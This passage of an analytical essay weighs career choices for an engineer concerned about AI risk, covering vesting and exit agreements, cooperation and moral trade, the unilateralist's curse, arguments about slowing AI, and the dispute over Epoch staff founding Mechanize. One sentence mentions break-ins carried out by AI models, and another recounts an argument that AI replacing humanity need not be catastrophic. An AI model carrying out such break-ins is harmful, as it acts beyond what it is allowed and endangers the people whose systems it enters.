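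The experience also has to make up for the time spent gaining it before it is too late to matter. Suppose she spends two years in offer A and then moves to the nonprofit. Each year at the company is worth 4.4 less than a year at the nonprofit, so she starts there 8.8 behind. Suppose that what she learned then adds a fifth of a typical worker's output each year, beyond what two years at the nonprofit would have taught her. This is worth 2 a year, so she breaks even 4.4 years after she moves. If the next three years matter most, she will spend only one of them at the nonprofit and recover only 2 of the 8.8 in that time.

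Whether the experience justifies the job therefore depends largely on how soon she expects advanced AI to arrive. The timescale in the 2024 review from 80,000 Hours would leave plenty of time to use two years of training, but the one implied by the organization's more urgent advice of late 2026 would not. An engineer cannot consistently use the longer timescale to justify taking the job and the shorter one to explain why AI safety is urgent.

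She would also have to make the move. Let *m* be the chance that she does, and suppose that otherwise she stays in product engineering. Each later year then yields 6*m* − 0.4(1 − *m*) on average, compared with 4 if she had gone to the nonprofit at the start. She catches up only if *m* is above 0.69, and if it is 0.8, catching up takes more than 12 years.

The plan looks better if she would learn something rare. If the experience added half a worker's output each year instead of a fifth, and she was certain to move, she would break even in less than two years. This might be true of someone who learned how to protect a frontier model from theft and took that knowledge to a government institute.

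80,000 Hours gives no figure for how many people take a capabilities job as preparation and later do safety work, so *m* is a guess. One of its experts warned against inertia in a comfortable role, "continually getting promoted, and never quite getting around" to the core safety problems. Another would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined to learn and gradually stopped worrying about AI. These warnings don't measure how often people make the move, and the well-known people who did are weak evidence, because those who meant to leave but stayed have no reason to announce it. A useful study would follow everyone who joined an AI company intending to leave for safety work and count how many had done so after three years.

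80,000 Hours is wary of the whole argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but does not reject it in every case. It recommends first trying hard to find another job that teaches the same skills, and the engineer already has two such options.

### What makes it hard to leave?

Companies usually hand over shares gradually, which is called vesting, so that staff lose money by leaving early. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined. A quarter vested after one year and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

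Suppose the engineer had the same schedule, and half of her $500,000 a year came from a four-year award of shares worth $1 million. She would get none of the shares if she resigned after eleven months, and if she resigned after two years she would give up $500,000, or $1 million if the share price had doubled. People call such arrangements golden handcuffs, and 80,000 Hours says they keep some employees in their jobs longer than the employees think is right. Some people leave anyway, as Coxon did before his Anthropic shares vested.

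Employees can't always sell their vested shares when they want money to spend or give. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back some shares, but only from people who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each person could sell up to a fifth of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million. When the company went public, eligible holders could transfer 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the annual results, according to IBTimes UK.

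Spending habits can make it just as hard to leave. If the engineer takes on a mortgage that she can only afford on $500,000 a year, she can no longer move to a job that pays $200,000. If she instead lives on $200,000 from the start, she could save enough in two years to resign without another job or to work unpaid for a while. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to keep savings outside the company and to be ready to quit.

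A former employee who still owns shares may also be unwelcome in jobs that require independence. Governments and outside evaluators might worry that she would go easy on a company whose success would make her richer, or be hard on its rivals. Transformer reports that Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026 recommends outside review of companies' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Selling her shares would remove most of this problem, but transfer rules might make her wait. The product job could therefore make her less eligible for the post she had planned to move to.

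OpenAI's exit agreements show how a company can use equity to control what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their equity. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was satisfied or because she had signed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. 80,000 Hours thinks a frontier company might still put pressure on former staff in other ways.

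Such an agreement would destroy much of the value of the experience for someone who plans to learn about AI inside a company and then warn the public or advise a government. The engineer should ask to see the exit terms and the rules on selling and donating shares before she accepts any offer. At that point she can refuse the terms without losing anything she has earned.

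## What does cooperation with people who disagree require?

The comparison of the three offers has mostly treated other people's plans as fixed. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this single-player thinking and warns that it misleads when other people respond to what you do. For example, an AI company may stop sharing information with evaluators who embarrass it, and accelerationists may campaign harder after safety advocates win a new law.

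The engineer has three separate reasons to cooperate with people who disagree with her. People with opposing aims can often all do better by working on something they all want. Joint projects depend on trust, which takes years to build and is easy to lose. And the people who disagree with her may know something she does not.

### What opponents gain from a shared aim

Suppose the engineer wants AI to arrive later and her friend Max wants it sooner. Each has one day a week to spare. If either spends it campaigning for the pace they prefer, that is worth +1 to the campaigner and −1 to the other. If either instead spends it helping to protect AI models from theft, which both want, that is worth +0.8 to each of them.

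| | Max works on security | Max campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **She works on security** | 1.6 each | She gets −0.2, he gets 1.8 |
| **She campaigns** | She gets 1.8, he gets −0.2 | 0 each |

Whatever Max does, the engineer does 0.2 better if she campaigns. Max can reason the same way. If both campaign, their campaigns cancel out and each gets 0, when each could have had 1.6. Good intentions do not help, because both believe their own campaign makes the world better.

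Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation is easier to sustain when the players expect to meet again. Suppose Max will work on security until he catches the engineer campaigning, and will then campaign in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, they can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in all. Cooperating throughout is worth 1.6/(1 − δ) to the engineer, while campaigning gets her 1.8 once and nothing afterwards. She does at least as well by cooperating if δ is at least 1/9.

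That assumes Max always finds out. If he notices only one betrayal in ten, δ has to be at least 0.56. The required δ is also higher when the shared aim is worth less. If security work were worth only 0.1 to each of them, they would still be better off both choosing it than both campaigning, but each would be much more tempted to campaign, and δ would have to be at least 0.82 even if Max noticed every betrayal.

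Reputation can replace repeated meetings if Max tells other people how she behaved, and so can an agreement with a penalty. If each of them left a deposit with a third person and lost it by campaigning, a deposit worth more than 0.2 would be enough to deter campaigning, or more than 2 if the chance of being caught was only one in ten. 80,000 Hours also lists common knowledge as a remedy, because people may be willing to switch to a better arrangement only when each knows that the others will too.

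The AI researcher Paul Christiano goes further, writing in a passage quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie* that he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any realistic hope that the other player would reciprocate. He asks what you would do if the other player were an exact copy of you, made a few seconds ago. The copy would presumably choose whatever you chose, so you would do better to cooperate. Max is not a copy of the engineer, but if they think alike, her decision is some evidence about his. On Christiano's view, she should cooperate if Max is more than 11 percentage points likelier to cooperate when she does than when she doesn't. Many people reject this reasoning because her choice does not cause his, and it would be unwise to rely on it with an opponent who has never heard the argument.

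Unlike in the game, the two sides are also not equally strong. An engineer's decision to give up campaigning for slower AI development does not persuade anyone at a frontier company to stop building AI. She needs someone on the other side who will give something up in return.

### Can people trade across a moral disagreement?

A moral trade is an agreement between people with different values that each side judges better by its own values. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two colleagues who disagree about guns. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group fighting a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group supporting it. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out. Both also support Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead.

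The sums don't have to match. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could divert $1,000 and still give $9,000 to gun control. The trade can also work if each person thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would then see the two opposing $1,000 gifts as equivalent to $500 for their own side, and should accept the trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

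This kind of deal suits disputes about AI because many people on both sides want the same things and disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is. Max could stop funding a campaign against AI regulation if the engineer stopped funding one in favour of it, and they could jointly fund work on model security.

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain, and receipts or deposits can help with that. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person would have acted differently without the bargain. If Max had already lost interest in the campaign, the engineer would be giving something up for nothing, and no receipt could show her that. Ord expects such deals to work best over a year or less, between friends who can believe each other about what they would otherwise have done.

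Kaufman's *Counterfactual Trust* describes a further problem with compromise charities. A gift to one may fill its budget sooner and free other donors to spend their money elsewhere. If those donors don't share your values, you may have helped to pay for something you oppose. For example, if the engineer funded model security that a frontier company would otherwise have paid for, the company could spend the savings on a larger model.

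People outside the deal may lose from it too. An evaluator might agree to keep an alarming test result quiet in exchange for better access to a company's models. Both might be happy with this, but the company's customers would be worse off. Moral trade can also reward threats. Someone who realised that safety donors would pay engineers to turn down capabilities jobs might apply for one just to be paid to refuse it. Ord expects people to stop making offers in areas where this happens often.

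Attempts to organise large-scale moral trade have not got far. Before the 2012 American presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to pair donations to one main party with equal amounts given to the other, and send the paired money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. For now, a deal between two people who know each other is much more realistic than one between the safety field and the AI industry.

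Someone can get part of the benefit without any deal, by choosing work that most people already want done. Christiano says this makes it easier to win approval and find help. He also gives some weight to other people's preferences for their own sake. *Considerations for growing the pie* adds that your friends may misuse power you help them gain, so it is safer to improve the outcome for everyone than to increase your own side's share. But it allows some self-defence, since a group that never protects its share encourages others to take it.

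By that standard, the nonprofit evaluation job does fairly well. An accelerationist has reason to want models tested for whether they would help make a biological weapon, because a disaster could lead to a ban. Product engineering does worse, since it advances one side's contested aim. But the ranking depends on how the nonprofit uses its results. If it publishes only findings that support a pause, accelerationists will see it as a campaign.

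### Why trust is worth the trouble

In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt ask how much effort people with important work to do should put into being friendly, honest and reliable. By their definition, considerate people give significant weight to how others would like to be treated when dealing with them. The direct benefits are usually small, as when a friendly email cheers someone up for a few minutes.

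The indirect benefits can be much larger, especially in a close community. If the engineer exaggerates a finding, her colleagues will trust her less and may trust one another less too. Outsiders may then doubt evaluators who had nothing to do with it. Effective altruists have an extra reason to be careful, because many people already suspect them of thinking the end justifies the means.

Being considerate has drawbacks. For example, an evaluator who always gives a company another month to respond may not publish until after the model is on sale. Schubert and colleagues accept that people sometimes have to be a nuisance to draw attention to a neglected problem. They also think it can be right to withdraw friendliness or help from someone who behaves badly, and to say openly why. But they would still be honest with that person, because if you lie to one company, everyone else will wonder whether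 you are lying to them too.

They treat considerateness as a long-term investment, worth less to people who think the next few years matter most. Someone who shares Rodriguez's short timescale therefore has less reason to build the safety field's reputation for the 2040s. Acting on that argument is dangerous, though, because people who feel sure that time is short may excuse almost anything. A good reputation can also be useful immediately, for example to an evaluator who finds something alarming next month and needs people to believe her.

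Ord notes that, under most consequentialist theories, keeping your side of a bargain is wrong if breaking it would do more good and nobody would ever find out. Anyone who knows that you care only about results therefore has a reason not to make a bargain with you.

Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, suggests a way to avoid the problem. When he considers an action, he pretends that choosing it would cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who makes that choice. Suppose a friend has told him a secret and he could do some good by repeating it. She would never have told him if she had known he would repeat it. He counts that as a harm, and it is usually larger than the benefit.

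Suppose the engineer takes the job on the company's safety team, intending to work slowly on anything that might help its products. By Christiano's rule, she has to imagine that the recruiter knew this from the start. The company would not have hired her, and it might have become wary of everyone else who worries about AI. The rule also counts against accepting offer A while pretending to share the company's enthusiasm. It allows her to warn the public about an imminent danger, because a company that is sincere about safety could know in advance that she would do that and still want her.

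A small chance of getting caught is a weaker excuse for cheating than it seems. Christiano compares a 50% chance of discovery with a 5% chance. People who rarely catch a certain kind of cheating have little other evidence about it, so they draw a stronger conclusion when they do catch it. If they react ten times as strongly in the 5% case, the expected damage is the same as in the 50% case.

Christiano's rule is looser than ordinary honesty in some respects. He treats a promise as a strong reason to be weighed against others, and says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself give away a secret. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we more easily trust a person who hates lying than one who worries about being known as a liar. Christiano later wrote that some of his attempts to justify common moral rules by their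 consequences had involved motivated reasoning, though he still endorsed the basic idea. An evaluator would do better with the stricter rule, because her reports are of little use if readers have to work out whether she had a good enough reason to lie.

### When one person can act for everybody

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits because he thought they could do little harm and would remind him of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and had not, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

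*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for someone to take a harmful action when any one of many well-meaning people can take it alone. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the person who acts is the one who has overestimated the benefits the most.

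Suppose releasing a powerful model to the public would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each developer who could release it estimates this value independently, with a random error drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error greater than 1, which has about a 16% chance of happening.

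If ten developers could each release such a model, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, which leaves an 82% chance that at least one releases it. With four developers, that chance is about 50%. The harm is about five times as likely with ten developers as with one, even though each developer is just as careful.

Developers who understand this can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence. To bring the overall risk back down to 16%, each of the ten would have to act only if its estimate was above about +1.1. For this reason, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* says the curse does not affect everyone who acts alone. A rational person can ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided not to act. In practice, though, few people know how many others have considered a plan and quietly dropped it.

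Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the curse. People might do this by sharing evidence, adjusting their own estimates, or leaving the decision to a group. They can go along with the group's decision and still keep their own opinion. A majority vote would work very well in the example, because the chance that at least six of the ten developers wrongly favour release is only about 0.2%.

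In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for restarting the work.

#### Where the principle stops working

The principle fits actions that a single person can complete, such as publishing a dangerous method or releasing a model that nobody can recall. Founding a company like Mechanize is closer to this than taking a job is. If the engineer turns down offer A, thousands of others will still build the company's products, and the harm grows with the number of people who do. The problem still affects her in a milder form, because people who worry about AI and accept product jobs anyway will tend to be those who most underestimate the harm. Her decision to accept may feel like an independent judgement when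 it only reflects an unusually low estimate of the harm.

The calculation also assumes that people make independent mistakes. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed study, they will either all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance of a release falls back to 16%, but a majority vote would then be no safer than one person's opinion. Consulting many safety researchers who have read the same essays is therefore less of a check than their number suggests.

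Caution can also block good plans. Suppose a plan is worth +1 but goes ahead only if ten people all agree. If each of them judges its value correctly 84% of the time, somebody will block it 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. An engineer who let any objector veto a project would therefore abandon most of the good projects she could take part in.

Historical cases are the hardest test of the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks, and that it isn't clear the world would have gained if everyone had followed their principle. But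 they respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse provided a useful correction. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* begins its case against them with their concession.

Neither side has counted the cases, and a fair count would need to include harmful projects that never happened because someone dissuaded the only person willing to do them. It seems sensible to apply the principle more strictly where a mistake would be permanent, as when someone publishes a model's weights. Coxon's resignation hardly needed his colleagues' approval, because if he was wrong, people could read the replies and change their minds.

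### With whom should the engineer cooperate?

The result of a vote depends on who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among those able to take the action, then point out its problems. If two of the three people able to carry out a plan favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it, the two should probably not get their way. The vote may also exclude people who would have been able to act if they had not decided long ago that it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among frontier AI companies would leave out everyone who refused to start one because they thought it was too dangerous.

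There is a case for excluding some capable people as well. If a company intends to release its model whatever the result of the vote, letting it vote would give it a say in limiting the others' freedom while it kept all of its own.

The engineer has the clearest reason to cooperate with other safety advocates, since they share her aim even when they dispute her methods. She can also coordinate with them in ways she couldn't with opponents. Suppose she would do 15 units of good a year on the company's safety team and 10 at the nonprofit, while another candidate would do 12 and 4, and each employer will hire one of them. If she joins the safety team because she would be better at it, and the other candidate joins the nonprofit, together they do 19 units of good a year. If they swap jobs, they do 22. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of coordination a portfolio approach. It works only if the candidates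 talk to each other and the employers are honest about whom else they might hire.

Funders have a narrower claim. A funder that pays the nonprofit to test models can reasonably expect the tests, an honest account of how the money was spent, and the disappointing results along with the good ones. Schubert and colleagues note that showing donors only the favourable evidence could raise more money but reduce trust. But accepting a funder's money does not oblige her to share its opinion of AI companies or to keep quiet when she disagrees.

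Her obligations to an AI company depend mostly on what she has agreed to. As an employee, she would owe it honest work and discretion about ordinary business. As an outside evaluator, she should test its models fairly and keep any legitimate promise of confidentiality. She isn't obliged to make the company succeed in either role.

The public is the hardest group to cooperate with because it can't negotiate and its members disagree with each other. It includes people who might die in an AI catastrophe and people with illnesses that faster AI development might help cure. The two-person game gives her little reason to consider any of them, since a stranger can't reward or punish her. It gives her much more reason to please a company that controls access to its models and may want to hire her later. Cooperation based only on what others can do for her therefore favours the powerful, so she also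 has to consider people who can do nothing for her.

### Has friendliness towards AI companies held back caution?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people worried about human extinction had been surprisingly unwilling to consider slowing AI down. One reason was that they feared betraying AI developers, many of whom were their friends. She cites Scott Alexander, who had listed this among the objections to slowing AI. On this view, good relations with developers help ensure that companies take safety seriously. Steven Byrnes expected attempts at regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

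Grace replies that caution is cooperative. Most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and in her reading of a survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. She also denies that researchers have a moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down takes away nothing they are entitled to. She finds it odd to call it cooperation when one side keeps quiet about what it wants while the other builds the dangerous thing.

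She accepts that developers might react badly, but argues that safety advocates should then say they fear punishment, not that they would be acting dishonourably. Talk of betrayal could even make the reaction worse. If you described every evening with friends as cheating on your partner, she says, your partner would have reason to feel hurt, although there is nothing wrong with seeing friends.

Grace also questions who "we" refers to, since even if safety researchers had to stay on good terms with AI companies, other people could campaign for slower progress without betraying anybody. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the reader who selected the essay for wider attention called the argument about cooperation interesting and said they had somehow never come across it. This is weak evidence for Grace's claim that people had neglected the subject.

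Grace's best point is the distinction between betrayal and punishment. Someone who promised a company her support and then secretly worked against it would be betraying it, but openly asking for regulation without having made such a promise is only disagreement.

Grace's claim that caution is cooperative with most researchers is weaker. A person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still want to go faster. Slowing them down might be justified, but it would go against what they want. Grace says the question would be more complicated if researchers were confident their work was safe. It is also complicated when they admit the danger and think the risk is worth taking.

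Alexander's practical worry is also still valid. Companies that listen to safety advocates are easier to slow down than companies that ignore them, so pressure could put the most reckless developer in the lead. That is a reason to seek rules that bind every company, but it does not show that asking for such rules is disloyal.

Later events support Grace's view more than Byrnes's. The employees' letter of July 2026 and Amodei's proposals that September suggest that many developers did not see the idea as an attack. However, both came after the break-ins by AI models, and developers might have received the idea less well in 2022. Talk of catastrophe has also made enemies in the Trump administration, but people had been worried about alienating the companies.

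If the engineer wants to support a slowdown in public, she should tell the company before she accepts a job on its safety team, and ask whether she could sign letters or speak to legislators. She should ask the nonprofit a similar question, because an evaluator that relies on companies for access may also prefer its staff to stay out of the public debate.

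## What did the founding of Mechanize put in dispute?

In April 2025 three people who worked or had worked at the nonprofit Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that would help automate human jobs. Funders worried about AI had paid for much of Epoch's research, and some effective altruists were angry. Chris Leong's complaint about lost trust and Ryan Greenblatt's remark about leverage come from the arguments that followed.

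Critics made four accusations, often together: that speeding up AI is harmful, that the founders had used money meant for understanding AI to accelerate it, that funders and employers would now find it harder to trust researchers, and that the founders had better ways to do good. Each accusation needs different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu was one of Epoch's seven founders. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues wrote in *Announcing Epoch* (2022) that they wanted to work out when and how transformative AI would arrive, so that grant-makers, policymakers and researchers could plan for it. Epoch collected data on the computing power companies use to train models, and later built tests of what models can do, including a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil worked there as researchers.

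On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil wrote in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) that their company would make simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They expected automation to bring explosive growth and much higher living standards, and wanted it as soon as possible. They also noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, which they called an absurdly large market.

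Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil would stay about another month. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Besiroglu he was a traitor. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck. In June its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it was natural for staff to move on to projects based on very different beliefs about AI. Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize, while another Epoch co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the safety organisation Apollo Research.

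Mechanize now sells training environments to leading AI companies. Each environment imitates a piece of real work, such as adding a feature to an app or fixing a bug. A model attempts the task and receives a grade, which the AI company uses as a reward signal in training. Mechanize is concentrating on software engineering but still wants to automate all valuable work. It does not train models itself, but selling these environments is capabilities work, since customers buy them to make their models more capable.

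Mechanize seems to be small. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists 30 to 50 employees and a $9.1 million investment in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation. Those figures come from a tracking site and may be wrong. In May, Mechanize's own website still named only its original investors.

### Who paid for Epoch, and what for?

Most of Epoch's grant money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The amounts below come from Epoch AI's *Funders*, and the grants' purposes come from Epoch and the funder.

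| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1.96 million | Study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI |
| February 2023 | $0.19 million | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6.92 million | Understand the pace of progress and forecast advanced AI and its economic effects |
| April 2024 | $4.13 million | Research on the trajectory and impact of AI |
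| March 2025 | $0.07 million | Improve the mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8.5 million | General support |
| March to October 2026 | $26.07 million | Mostly general support, with some for computing and for tracking data centres |

Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates the $4.13 million grant to February 2025. Whichever date is correct, Epoch had received about $13.3 million from this funder before the month Mechanize launched.

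Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) places the first grant under "potential risks from advanced AI", a heading the funder also used for later grants. The heading shows why Open Philanthropy cared about the research, but none of the stated purposes includes slowing AI down. When Epoch appealed for donations in early 2023, it said it wanted to enable better governance by studying how AI progress happens and which levers could influence it. A donor could reasonably have expected this to help people trying to make AI safe, but the same knowledge is also useful to someone who wants to speed AI up.

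### Does speeding up AI do harm?

Barnett's main argument is that faster AI will bring large medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. People who favour caution often reply that extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations. Barnett answers that if AI replaced people, a civilisation of AIs could continue, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing of value behind. He thinks future AIs are quite likely to matter morally, and that utilitarians have no good reason to value human lives above theirs.

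He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, but denies that it would destroy almost everything valuable about the future. If he is right, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction cannot justify a long delay that causes many people alive today to die.

Some of his critics think this comes close to excusing genocide whenever the replacements would be happier. A less hostile objection is that someone who cares as much about AIs as about people still has a reason to slow down. Developers could use the time to study which traits make AIs cooperative and peaceful, and build those traits into the systems that might inherit the world.

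Barnett also considers catastrophe less likely than his critics do. He doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to take over. He expects people to be able to check a model slightly smarter than themselves, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. He then expects them to use that model to help align the next one. A critic replied that when researchers tried passing supervision up a chain of models, it helped with chess puzzles but not with training a model to judge chatbot answers.

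Critics thought Mechanize's decision to start with software engineering was even more dangerous, because AI that writes software can speed up AI research. Barnett thought this was unlikely to become a runaway process, and that programming mattered mainly because programmers earn a large and growing share of office workers' wages. It is harder to take for granted that a runaway is unlikely now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code and the employees have warned about automated research in their letter of July 2026. Neither fact shows that a runaway has begun, but Barnett's argument now depends more heavily on one not happening.

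Whether speeding up AI is worthwhile also depends on when AGI will arrive. Bringing AI forward by a month delivers its benefits a month sooner whenever it arrives, but losing a month of safety research matters more if only two years remain than if 40 do. Around the time of the launch, one of the founders said he expected AGI to take another 30 to 40 years. Leong suggested that people who feared stagnation could wait until progress had stalled before trying to speed it up.

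To prove that Mechanize does harm, a critic would need to know how much sooner AI will arrive because of the company and how much danger the lost time adds, and nobody has measured either. Someone worried about AI risk still has good reason to think the work is harmful, since the company makes the leading models better at the tasks its customers care about. But harm wouldn't show that Barnett betrayed anyone, because he could have acted in good faith and been badly wrong about AI.

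### Did the founders misuse money meant for understanding AI?

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Barnett of taking money from people who wanted to slow AI down and using the results to speed it up. Leong pointed out that the funders had wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding up AI, and the critic corrected the accusation.

Barnett denied both versions. He said he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI and redirected them, and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, including none of the philanthropic money he had received in the past. He also said its founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. Leong thought "meaningfully" could be interpreted very broadly. Barnett complained that people kept treating an accusation as credible although he had denied it and nobody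 had produced any evidence. The accusers have the burden of proof, but Barnett's denial would still be true if Mechanize had made some minor use of Epoch's work.

A grant agreement that ruled out this kind of company, or Epoch AI's private data or code in a Mechanize product, would be strong evidence against the founders, but critics produced neither. Epoch said it might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there, but did not say whether it had made such a deal with Mechanize.

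Epoch publishes most of its research, so a stranger could have used it to plan a similar company. But in 2022 Sevilla said that Epoch shared some unpublished work privately, so its staff may have learned things that other founders could not. Whether this helped Mechanize is unknown. Epoch also admits that some of its projects may speed up AI even if no one uses them to start a company, because a good benchmark shows developers where their models fail.

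#### Broken promises and disappointed hopes

Suppose your aunt pays for your cookery course because she hopes you will cook for a homeless shelter, and you open a steakhouse instead. If you promised her you would cook for the shelter, you have betrayed her. If you never promised anything, she is only disappointed. In a third case, between these two, you made no promise but encouraged her to believe you would do it because you wanted her to keep paying.

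Barnett had argued online against slowing AI for at least two years before the launch, so a funder or colleague who read his posts knew where he stood. Because he had openly rejected the cause of slowing AI, he could hardly be a traitor to it.

The complaint against Besiroglu is somewhat stronger because he helped found Epoch and present it to funders. In 2022 Epoch's policy was to withhold a publication if staff concluded it would do more harm than good, which might have reassured a funder who feared that the research would speed up AI. But the policy did not limit where staff could work afterwards. To show that Besiroglu deceived anyone, critics would need evidence that he already planned to accelerate AI while encouraging funders to believe otherwise, and no such evidence has come to light.

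He and Erdil also stayed at Epoch for a while after launching Mechanize, which created a conflict of interest. Epoch knew about the company by then and publicly wished them well. It is less clear when they began planning it, or what Epoch's funders knew.

#### What do researchers owe their past funders?

Barnett called it absurd to suggest that he must always act on the views of people who once funded his employer. A permanent duty like that would be unreasonable because it would stop researchers from changing their minds when the evidence changes, which is part of what funders pay them to do.

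Another participant proposed a weaker duty, that someone who accepts substantial resources from one side of a dispute should wait for a limited time before going to work for the other. Even so, this participant would probably not have faulted Barnett. A funder can ask for a waiting period in the grant agreement, which the researcher can accept or refuse. Imposing one after the researcher has left is much less fair.

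Organisations can also change their minds. In early 2023 Epoch sought $6.07 million to cover the two years to September 2025. By April 2025 Sevilla had become more sceptical of AI risk and personally favoured faster development, though he said his staff held a range of views. One forum participant asked whether an organisation that changes this much should offer to return unspent money. A campaign group that abandons its cause probably should, but Epoch has a better case for keeping the money because it had promised research on AI trends and continued to produce it.

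The engineer could face a similar problem if she joined the nonprofit and moved to the company's product team two years later. She could take her general skill at testing models, but not the nonprofit's unreleased tests or another company's confidential results. If she already thinks she might move, she should tell the nonprofit before she starts, so it can decide which information to share with her.

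### Did Mechanize damage trust?

Leong argued that forecasting organisations need staff with different views, because a group that agrees about AI will overlook its own mistakes. They also need outsiders to share information freely. But people will be less willing to hire or confide in someone sceptical of AI risk if they think that person may later use what they learn to build more powerful AI. Three people from Epoch had done something like this, and Leong thought it quite likely that Epoch would find it harder to raise money. His argument does not depend on anyone having broken a promise.

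The funding record does not support his prediction. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Epoch about $26.1 million, roughly twice what it had given before the month of the launch. By then Sevilla had publicly said that Epoch was neutral on whether AI progress was good, so the funder knew Epoch's position. The April 2025 grant is weaker evidence, because the decision may have come before the announcement. Epoch might also have received even more without the dispute. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety was growing quickly, and a large general grant may have to last several years.

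Money is only one sign of trust. An AI company or safety researcher might have stopped sharing unpublished findings with Epoch, or an employer might have rejected a good candidate for being too optimistic about AI, but people rarely announce such decisions. A survey of researchers could show what they had stopped sharing since April 2025, and with whom, but nobody involved in the dispute cited one, so the harm to trust is plausible but its size is unknown.

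Leong suggested that employers should pay more attention to whom they empower. One reader objected that an organisation which hires only people who expect AGI soon will predict that AGI is coming soon. Leong replied that he wanted a range of opinions about AI and shared rules of conduct, perhaps including contracts that would stop forecasters from leaving to found companies like Mechanize. But courts in many places will not enforce contracts that stop people from working for competitors, and strong social pressure would drive away the sceptics he wanted to include.

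An employer could avoid much of this problem with a narrower rule that requires staff to keep unpublished findings confidential and to disclose any outside company as soon as they start planning it. A sceptic could accept both conditions without pretending to fear AI. The rule would not have prevented Mechanize, but with it Epoch could have kept Mechanize's founders away from sensitive work before they left.

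### Did the founders have better options?

Greenblatt made his remark while defending Barnett against the charge that he had really founded the company to cash in on the AI boom. Greenblatt called this a strawman, since Barnett had given other reasons, but he also thought there was "probably something more leveraged to do" and gave some weight to cooperativeness.

This accusation could hold even if faster AI is good. The founders valued the wages they might automate at tens of trillions of dollars, which gives investors a clear reason to fund the work. An optimist about AI might therefore do more good where investors see less profit. Separately, some critics suspected that the money had affected the founders' judgement.

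The founders could reply that they had noticed a neglected obstacle. They said in their announcement that current models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans, and that better training environments would help. If few others had seen this in 2025, three specialists in measuring AI might have had unusual leverage by working on it. They also seem to have considered at least one alternative, because Mechanize lists an essay called *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*.

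To settle the question, the founders would have to compare Mechanize with the best other projects open to them. Barnett's forum posts explain why he thinks accelerating AI is good, but that does not show Mechanize was the best way for him to help people. Greenblatt's doubt is reasonable but unproven, because he did not name a better project.

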